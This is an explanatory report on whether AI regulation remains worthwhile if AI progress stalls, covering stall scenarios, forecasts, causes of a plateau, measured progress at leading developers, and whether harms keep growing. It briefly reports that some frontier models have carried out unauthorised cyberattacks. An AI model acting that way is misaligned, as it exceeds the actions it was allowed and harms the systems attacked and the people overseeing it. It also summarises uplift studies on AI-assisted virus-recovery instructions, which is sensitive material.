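# Is AI regulation still worth having if AI progress stalls?

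## What would it mean for AI progress to stall, and which regulation is in question?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of binding rules that governments make for building, selling and using AI systems. Much of the argument for these rules concerns systems far more capable than those on sale today, so people disagree about how much of it would still hold if AI stopped improving.

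Some see regulation mostly as insurance against much stronger AI, and on that view it would lose its point if progress stalled. Advocates of regulation often argue from rapid progress themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and his case rests on how fast AI is improving. In four years, he argued, AI models had gone from barely writing a line of coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also said governments might need still more aggressive rules if AI became more of a threat. If rules should tighten as the threat grows, it is fair to ask why they should not loosen, or never be adopted,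 if it stops growing.

Others answer that AI already in use needs rules whether or not progress stalls. Branch and Beller (2026) wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen, in *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, that real harms were "accumulating rapidly". In one of their cases, an AI security system in Baltimore mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun, and school administrators called the police. The same mistake could happen again elsewhere even if AI never improved.

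The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a lull weakens political support for rules just when governments most need to prepare for the next advance.

The insurance view holds only if most of the danger lies above the level AI has reached when it stalls. The present-harm view holds only if existing systems do enough damage, as more people use them, to justify the cost of rules. The preparation view holds only if the stall ends. Whether these conditions are met depends on the kind of stall.

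### Four properties of a stall

AI progress stalls, or plateaus, when frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, stop improving or nearly stop. It slows down when they keep improving, but clearly more slowly than before. During a stall, the use of existing systems may still spread, and cheaper models may still catch up with the frontier.

AI progress can continue after one technique stops producing gains, so that alone is not a stall. For about a decade, developers got most of their gains by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. From 2024 they also trained models to reason step by step, rewarding them for reaching answers that someone could check. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the case in which pretraining stops producing gains but newer methods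 keep progress rapid. People who watched only pretraining would then wrongly conclude that AI progress had stalled.

Genuine stalls can differ in their level, cause, length and breadth.

The stall level is how capable AI already is when the stall begins, so a later stall means a higher level. One common yardstick comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of software task, in time taken by human professionals, that a model completes about half the time. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives METR's figures as roughly 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. It adds that the measure covers one kind of work at partial reliability, so a model that does well on it may still fail at messier jobs. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December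 2026) reports that frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems expertly on their own, and that some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A stall beginning at that point would leave a very different technology in use from one beginning two years earlier, when most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures.

AI progress may stall for technical reasons. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed that Stanford's long-running study of AI found that scaling is hitting limits. Progress may also stall for lack of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million each in computing, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion each. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply. Developers may also run short of chips or electricity. War or a trade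 conflict may interrupt the supply of chips, which is how progress slows in one of the British scenarios.

Governments or companies may also slow AI down on purpose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei disclosed on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Neither step would stall progress, but they show that its pace is partly a matter of choice.

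The cause of a stall determines what would end it. If investors have pulled out, they can return within a year or two, but a stall caused by a technical limit may last until someone has a new idea. A stall caused by a law lasts as long as the law does, provided that developers everywhere obey it.

Stalls vary in length. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. That plateau has lasted for more than sixty years. AI has had shorter plateaus, the "AI winters", in which funding and interest fell before returning. Leicht expects any new plateau to be temporary too, whether its cause is economic or technical, because computing power and algorithms would keep getting cheaper and better until investment became profitable again. His argument depends on some progress continuing during the plateau,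 which a hard technical limit might prevent.

Finally, a stall could vary in breadth, affecting all abilities or only some. AI could stop improving at open-ended work but keep getting better at proving theorems or writing code, where computers can check each answer and so generate large amounts of training data. A stall in robotics alone would matter much more to a warehouse than to a law firm.

### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

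The best-known attempt to describe these possibilities is *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), a February 2026 working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Drawing on expert interviews and trends in test results, it sorts the long-run courses AI capability might take into four classes: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives no probabilities for these and finds too little evidence to rule any of them out.

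If progress stalls, the leading systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, but are more polished and better integrated into other products. They answer questions from a huge store of knowledge, handle some university-level mathematics, and quickly finish many well-defined tasks that would take a person hours. They still make things up, and people have to write detailed prompts, supply background and review the output. They have no robust way to learn a new skill, and their memory amounts to keeping notes. They lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, and in the physical world they manage only simple jobs in tightly controlled settings.

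If progress slows, AI in 2030 is much better than that and works as a useful assistant. It reasons at a researcher's level in structured fields such as mathematics, corrects many of its own errors, and finishes well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. It can use a computer and, in a limited way, deal with other people on its user's behalf. Humans still define the tasks and review the important decisions. AI is still weak at learning on the job, and robots stay mostly in laboratories and warehouses.

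The other two classes involve much more capable AI. Under continued progress, AI performs many professional tasks that take a human a month, while people set the direction and limits. Under acceleration, AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive work generally.

Hobbs and colleagues also give numerical estimates for the two lower classes. The table shows the estimated length of task, in human working time, that AI could complete more than half the time by mid-2030.

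| Kind of task | Progress stalls | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Answering PhD-level science questions | 1 day | more than 1 month |
| Solving hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Writing software | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without a human taking over | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Operating a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
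| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

In the stall scenario, the task lengths that AI could manage when the scenarios were written double once more and then stop growing. In the slowdown scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer. Task lengths vary widely within each column. Even in a stall, AI handles a day's worth of science questions but only three or four minutes of clicking through a computer screen.

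The lower column of software estimates is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their stall scenario, AI in 2030 completes software tasks of about 4 hours. METR's figure for February 2026, the month the paper came out, was three times that. The four classes still describe how progress might run, but a stall starting at the end of 2026 would begin far above the level in the OECD paper, so the paper may overstate AI's limits in a stall.

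The paper adds variants to each class to account for breadth. In one variant of the stall, AI improves only as a narrow tool for tasks like coding, theorem proving or supporting a medical diagnosis. In another, developers build somewhat more reliable agents, which carry out simple computer tasks by themselves, from models that are otherwise no more creative or socially able than before. Both are stalls under the OECD's scheme, though a regulator responsible for computer security or medical devices might well see them as progress.

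None of the British government's five AI scenarios, which officials use to test policies across departments, includes a stall. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario's AI capability from 1 to 5, and even the lowest score means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. The two slowest scenarios are slowdowns rather than stalls by the definitions above, because progress loses speed after 2028 but AI still writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity by 2030. Testing a policy against all five would therefore not show how it would fare on a true plateau. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, including a new AI winter.

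### Capability and diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to more users, products and uses. It can continue long after the capability stops improving. Airliners have hardly got faster since 1960, but flying has gone from a luxury to an ordinary way to travel, and almost all of mass air travel's effects on cities, tourism and the climate have come since then.

AI has a similar backlog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software developers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. If every laboratory stopped improving its models tomorrow, hospitals would still be installing the existing ones in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly describe a stall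 in which adoption and application development continue throughout.

Capability and diffusion are not fully separate. Engineers can make a product do more without changing the underlying model by adding scaffolding, meaning tools, prompts and other software that let the model search the web, keep notes or check its own work. The Government Office for Science expects such gains even if progress slows significantly. In the strict sense, progress would stall only if scaffolding also stopped adding much.

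### Four kinds of regulation

Whether regulation is still worth having in a stall depends on the measure, because different measures act on different things. Regulation does not include promises, such as the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP reports that the accord is voluntary, and it is not legally binding.

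Use rules govern what people may use AI for and how deployed systems must behave. The standard example is the European Union's AI Act, which treats uses such as credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*.

Developer rules place duties on the companies that build frontier models, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents or submitting to audits. California's SB 53 is one such rule, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists it with comparable laws in New York and Illinois.

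Development limits cap, license, slow or ban the building of more capable models. The clearest example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that is unlikely to pass Congress. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

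State capacity is the staff, access and testing ability that let a government understand and oversee AI. It is a precondition for regulation, because it doesn't require companies to do anything. But governments have to fund it, and legislators debate it in the same bills as regulation. In the US, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for the federal government.

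A single law can combine several of these. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives outlined in November 2026, would require safety frameworks and incident reports (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. If progress stalled, there would be no growth to limit, but incident reports would still come in.

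## How likely is a stall, and how long would it last?

Few people have published a probability for a stall, and nobody has a reliable method for producing one. The OECD gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its scenarios. But one of its key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", which is a forecast, without a probability, that no stall will happen before 2030.

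### Estimates with numbers

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for decision-makers, gives a 5% chance that AI plateaus over the next 36 months, a 50% chance that it continues at roughly its recent pace, and a 45% chance that it accelerates. The institute calls these best guesses, which its staff reached by judgement after reviewing evidence up to about February 2026 on four drivers of progress: training methods, agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. They consider a plateau unlikely because all four were advancing, and progress would have to reverse on all of them at once. They think only an outside shock, such as a major accident, a geopolitical crisis or a shortage of resources, could plausibly cause that.

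The 5% estimate may be too low, because the four drivers are less independent than it assumes. Agents, automated research and the newest robots depend on similar models, similar chips and often the same investors, so a single failure could stop several of them at once. The institute observes that in a plateau "constraints in one area limit progress across all". It also leaves computing power and energy out of its drivers because it assumes past decisions have largely settled their supply for the next three years. That is a fair assumption about construction schedules, but a war or a financial crisis would upset it.

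The institute's definitions also lower the figure. They count a plateau only if frontier models improve no more than marginally over the whole period, so rapid improvement until 2028 followed by a stop would fit "continued pace" better. They also have no separate category for a marked slowdown. The 5% is therefore best read as the chance of an almost immediate standstill that lasts three years. The chance that a stall begins at some point in those years must be higher.

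The other often-quoted figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would pick each one, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 28% to pick the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one.

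The institute first presented these numbers as probabilities, but critics objected that they are forecasts of how the panel will vote. Two panellists could both answer 30% for the slow scenario, even if one is almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose it and the other thinks this only a little more likely than not. Another panellist might see a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI and a 49% chance of almost no progress. Nearly everyone would vote for the rapid scenario if the leap came, so it is unclear whether this panellist should answer 51% or something near 100%. The institute accepted the point in December 2025 and changed its wording to say what the panellists had forecast. Its researchers still defend the method because they can score the answers against a future vote where no objective test exists.

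The slow scenario is also far from a stall. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panellists had no slower scenario to choose. The researchers replied, correctly, that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, but this means the 28% combines a complete stall, a slowdown and substantial steady progress. It shows only that many experts took modest progress seriously in 2025.

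In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates don't supply the missing number, because they are equally consistent with a stall of several years and with steady progress towards a very demanding target.

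### What could bring progress to a halt

The most discussed potential cause of a stall is diminishing returns to training. Developers have relied on scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute (the amount of computation used to train it). Hobbs and colleagues stress that these are patterns in past results with only partial theoretical backing, so the next large increase in scale may bring little improvement. Gains from training models to reason also seem to carry over to other kinds of work less readily than gains from pretraining did. Developers expanded reasoning training quickly from a small base, and its growth has to slow once it takes up most of the compute they own, which Hobbs and colleagues expected to happen by about 2026.

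The argument against a hard stop is that developers improve AI in many ways at once. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute such gains largely to accumulated small changes, and less to breakthroughs. Progress of that kind is more likely to slow gradually than to stop suddenly. Genewein and colleagues still think it may "equally be the case" that current methods reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

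Developers could also run short of data. They have already used much of the good text on the internet, and a growing share of new text comes from AI, which may make it worse training material. Their main response is to have models generate practice problems and learn from the results. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a data shortage would probably slow progress in open-ended work well before it affected mathematics or coding.

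Electricity looks like a later constraint. Hobbs and colleagues report estimates that power would begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030. By then, a single run could use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The appliedAI Institute adds that a data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation, so companies have already committed to most of the data centres they will have by 2029. Local shortages of power or water may delay particular sites but are unlikely to stop all the leading developers at once.

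Memory chips are a more immediate problem. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. Ordinary buyers have borne much of the burden so far, and IDC expects shipments of both phones and computers to fall by about 14% in 2026. The shortage makes AI more expensive, but AI companies are still getting the chips.

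A war over Taiwan could do far more damage, because the island dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, cites forecasters who put a 30% chance on a Chinese invasion before 2035. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 10% for any three-year period, twice the 5% chance the appliedAI Institute gives for a plateau from all causes. An invasion might not cause a plateau, because developers would still have the chips they had already installed and could keep improving their algorithms, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC plans to make 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona. But if an invasion had just a 50% chance of stalling AI, that risk alone would account for the institute's entire 5%.

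The remaining way AI progress could stall is through a lack of money. Technology shares had their worst day in a year on November 5, 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and slower data centre construction after the Democrats' midterm victory. But falling share prices slow AI down only if companies then spend less, and investors were still funding AI companies. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to AP.

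Genewein and colleagues break the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, into three factors. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. If spending stayed level, the other two factors would still multiply it by 4.5 a year. If the compute budget fell by 90% and stayed there, effective compute would drop to a tenth, then return to its earlier level in about eighteen months at that rate.

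This calculation is too optimistic. The same budgets pay for the researchers and experiments behind better algorithms, so a deep cut would slow algorithmic progress too. A given increase in effective compute may also improve capability less than before. Still, the calculation suggests that a fall in investment would be more likely to cause a slowdown or a short stall than a long one, unless something else went wrong at the same time.

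### The pace in late 2026

None of these causes has visibly taken hold. At two leading developers, the evidence from late 2026 points to faster progress.

METR, the evaluator whose task-length measure appears above, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR estimated that AI use in research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This matters for the odds of a stall because it means developers have found a source of progress besides ever larger training runs.

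METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR changed its understanding of these bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in this conclusion. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up also ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the speed-up look larger, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

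Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the removal as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi accepts METR's result but concedes that the public models alone would support a different reading, that one model, Mythos, was a step up and the underlying pace had not changed. Even METR's lowest figure describes faster progress than before, so these doubts concern how much AI progress has accelerated.

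In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict the next fragment of text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries could come in pretraining as soon as 2027. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

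Caution is warranted here too, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also credits most of the gain to long-term research and investment in compute, and less of it to automation. If so, progress there still depends heavily on spending.

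Google DeepMind, the third leading developer, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not significantly sped up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so the company's view may be shifting.

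Sceptics have a stronger case against the more dramatic forecasts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real work than in tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular extrapolations implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on one of its four measures. That measure gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Both findings suggest that tests overstate general progress, but AI still improved in Naam's data.

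### Stalls that critics announced too early

People have declared a stall at least twice in recent years, and both times AI soon improved sharply. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Leaks suggested the same at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and prominent sceptics concluded that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, was hitting a wall. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining was only one stage of development. OpenAI's o1 models had just shown that a model could do better by spending more computation on each problem, which also produced material for further training.

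Doubts about scaling returned in 2025. In February, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people. In August, many users found GPT-5 a smaller advance than they had expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. This seemed to confirm that scaling was over.

Transformer offered a more mundane explanation. Training a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 would have required, for months, at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training was a way to get better results with less computing power. A company releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would need its capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You of Epoch AI considered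 unrealistic. Transformer therefore described a pause in scaling that would end as new data centres opened.

For this period, the table gives METR's estimates of the length of software task that each model could complete about half the time. The figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*; The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*; and Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

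| Date | Model | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos | 16 hours |

By this measure, AI improved fourfold in the six months after GPT-5. The later figures are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. But even 5 hours would be an improvement on GPT-5.

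The critics of 2024 were partly right. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's published record shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's pretraining plateaued, but AI kept improving through reasoning and other later stages of training, and pretraining began to improve again in 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus maintains that his essay *Deep learning is hitting a wall* was about the limits of pure scaling, and that many recent gains came from adding tools such as code interpreters.

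Anyone who announces a stall after one disappointing release is therefore likely to be wrong. Outsiders also cannot see the models that companies have trained but not released. OpenAI's measure could itself produce a false alarm, because text is never fully predictable. As models approach the unknown limit of how well text can be predicted, their scores will seem to level off while the models keep improving. To tell a stall from a pause, a government would probably need about a year of flat results on varied tests from several developers, ideally including their unreleased models.

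False alarms do not rule out a real stall. Progress in aircraft speed looked steady until it stopped, and forecasters who extrapolated it in 1955 would have been right for several years.

### How long a stall might last

The main historical evidence comes from the two AI winters. The first began in the mid-1970s. A 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill persuaded the British government that AI research had not met its promises, and the government withdrew most of its support. The US defence research agency also cut funding. Money returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. These proved brittle and expensive to maintain, and in 1987 the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed. The second winter lasted into the 1990s. Historians disagree about the exact dates, but each winter lasted roughly six years or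 a little longer.

Funding and interest fell in these winters but research continued, so they mainly show how long money can take to return. Methods for training neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, spread widely in 1986, and banks were using such networks to read cheques in the 1990s. The technical wait was much longer. Neural networks became the dominant approach only after 2012, when researchers had enough data and computing power to show how well they worked. A funding slump might therefore last several years, and a stall caused by a missing idea or ingredient a few decades, though two winters are a very small sample.

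AI now has far more support than it had in earlier winters. In 1974 a few government agencies could end most of the work by withdrawing their funding. By late 2025 ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, according to the Government Office for Science. Paying customers would keep some research going even if investors left. AI can also now help researchers look for new ideas, which it could not do in earlier winters. If METR is right that AI already drives most of Anthropic's speed-up, researchers would have capable assistants during a stall and good reason to use them to overcome it.

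The present boom is more fragile in other respects. It needs far more money than the expert systems boom did, so a loss of confidence could remove more funding at once. Nearly all leading developers also use closely related methods, and a basic flaw in those methods would affect them all. Some laboratories are pursuing alternatives, but they are much smaller.

Strong demand does not guarantee a quick recovery either. Hobbs and colleagues compare a slowdown in AI to the one in antibiotic discovery. Scientists discovered new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then found fewer as they exhausted what existing methods could reach. Discovery has not returned to its earlier pace, even though the world has badly wanted new antibiotics ever since.

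On this evidence, a stall caused by a loss of investment would most likely last between one and six years. A destroyed chip supply would take years to replace because new factories take that long to build. A stall caused by a technical limit would have no set length, though a wait as long as the one before 2012 is less likely now that AI can help with research.

### The level at which AI would freeze

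If a stall began now, it would leave AI well above the OECD's stall scenario, in which the length of software tasks AI can complete levels off at about 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 4 hours by December 2025, two months before the OECD's paper came out, and Claude Mythos reached 16 hours in May 2026.

The gap is also wide in mathematics. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI manages some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that, by late 2026, had proved a result about the equations of fluid flow and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of which a computer could check line by line. They also list runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

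The OECD's description of AI as unreliable has held up better. Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 could finish tasks of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, but only 27-minute tasks at 80%. If progress stalled today, AI systems would sometimes do remarkable work and sometimes fail at ordinary jobs, and people would still have to check the results.

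The public would not notice a stall immediately, because the leading companies hold back models that are better than the ones they sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three such models at Anthropic, whose training finished between July and October 2026. If research stopped tomorrow, the AI available to customers could keep improving for months as companies released models they had already built.

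## Would harm from AI stop growing if its capabilities did?

Harm from AI would probably keep growing for a year or more after its capabilities stopped improving. The harm depends partly on how capable the best model is, but also on how many people use AI, what they let it do, how much it costs and whether anyone can withdraw it. Those other factors would keep changing during a stall. If the stall lasted long enough, some harms could decline as people learned to defend themselves.

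### Why harm might level off

The most frightening predictions about AI involve systems far stronger than today's. Only the last of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 has AI taking significant control of critical systems, and in that scenario AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If AI never became that capable, this danger would not arise, however widely people used weaker systems.

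Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-developed argument about the remaining dangers in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that society can absorb new means of attack if it invests in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is software security. Fuzzers, programs that test software with unexpected inputs, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them as well as attackers and had better access to their own systems, and software became safer as a result. They make a similar case about biological weapons. An attacker with good instructions still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

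They also expect institutions to have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

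A stall should make the defenders' job even easier. While AI is improving, an organisation that has prepared for one model soon faces a better one. In a stall, attackers could still find new uses for existing models, but a company that fixed a flaw would not have to worry about a more capable model finding another.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls run with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals reveals little about cyberattacks on hospitals or companies.

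Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They recall that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet, and they think AI will put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They also accept that attackers can skip the organisational changes that delay everyone else, so their point about slow adoption is more reassuring about accidents and job losses than about deliberate attacks. They also think the risks of AI arise mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, so if they are right, most of the risks would remain after development ended.

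Some of the gravest harms may also be possible without stronger systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing feasible instructions than those who had only the internet, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Following the instructions is much harder than writing them, so this does not show that a novice could make a weapon. But several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Those models would remain in use if AI progress stalled.

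### More people using AI for more sensitive things

Wider use brings more harm even if AI never changes. If a system makes a harmful mistake once in every 100,000 uses, a hundred times as much use will produce a hundred times as many harmful mistakes.

AI use could still grow a lot. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many users also spend little time using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

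People are also using AI for more sensitive things. AISI found that over a third of UK citizens had used it for emotional support or social interaction, and that people increasingly trusted AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An agent that misreads an instruction could do much more harm when moving money than when booking a table.

Even a fairly simple system can do harm in the wrong place. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was useless for spotting cases that doctors had not yet noticed.

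Experience should reduce the error rate, since hospitals can drop bad tools and doctors can learn when to distrust good ones. Total harm grows only if use rises faster than the error rate falls. That seems likely for AI agents in particular, because people tend to check agents less as they come to trust them.

### Better software around the same model

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to build scaffolding for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The task was to answer questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The strong models could see only 5% of the questions while they worked. They wrote code that sorted questions by type, did some of the reasoning and made sure answers were in the right format. With the best scaffolding, the weaker model's average accuracy on the full tests rose from 49% to 91%.

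That gain is close to the most that scaffolding can produce. On one of the four tests, the strong models found that fixed rules could supply the answers, so part of the gain came from the test being easy to exploit. Qian and colleagues found that scaffolding helped GPT-5.4-mini more than it helped a stronger model.

Scaffolding seems to help less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, compares how well models fix software problems with different scaffolding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved 33.6% to 53.6% of them, depending on the scaffolding, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, solved 73.2% to 77.6%. AISI saw the same pattern. In late 2024 the best scaffolding raised success rates on software tasks by almost 40%, but the gap had narrowed by the end of 2025. AISI cautions that the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

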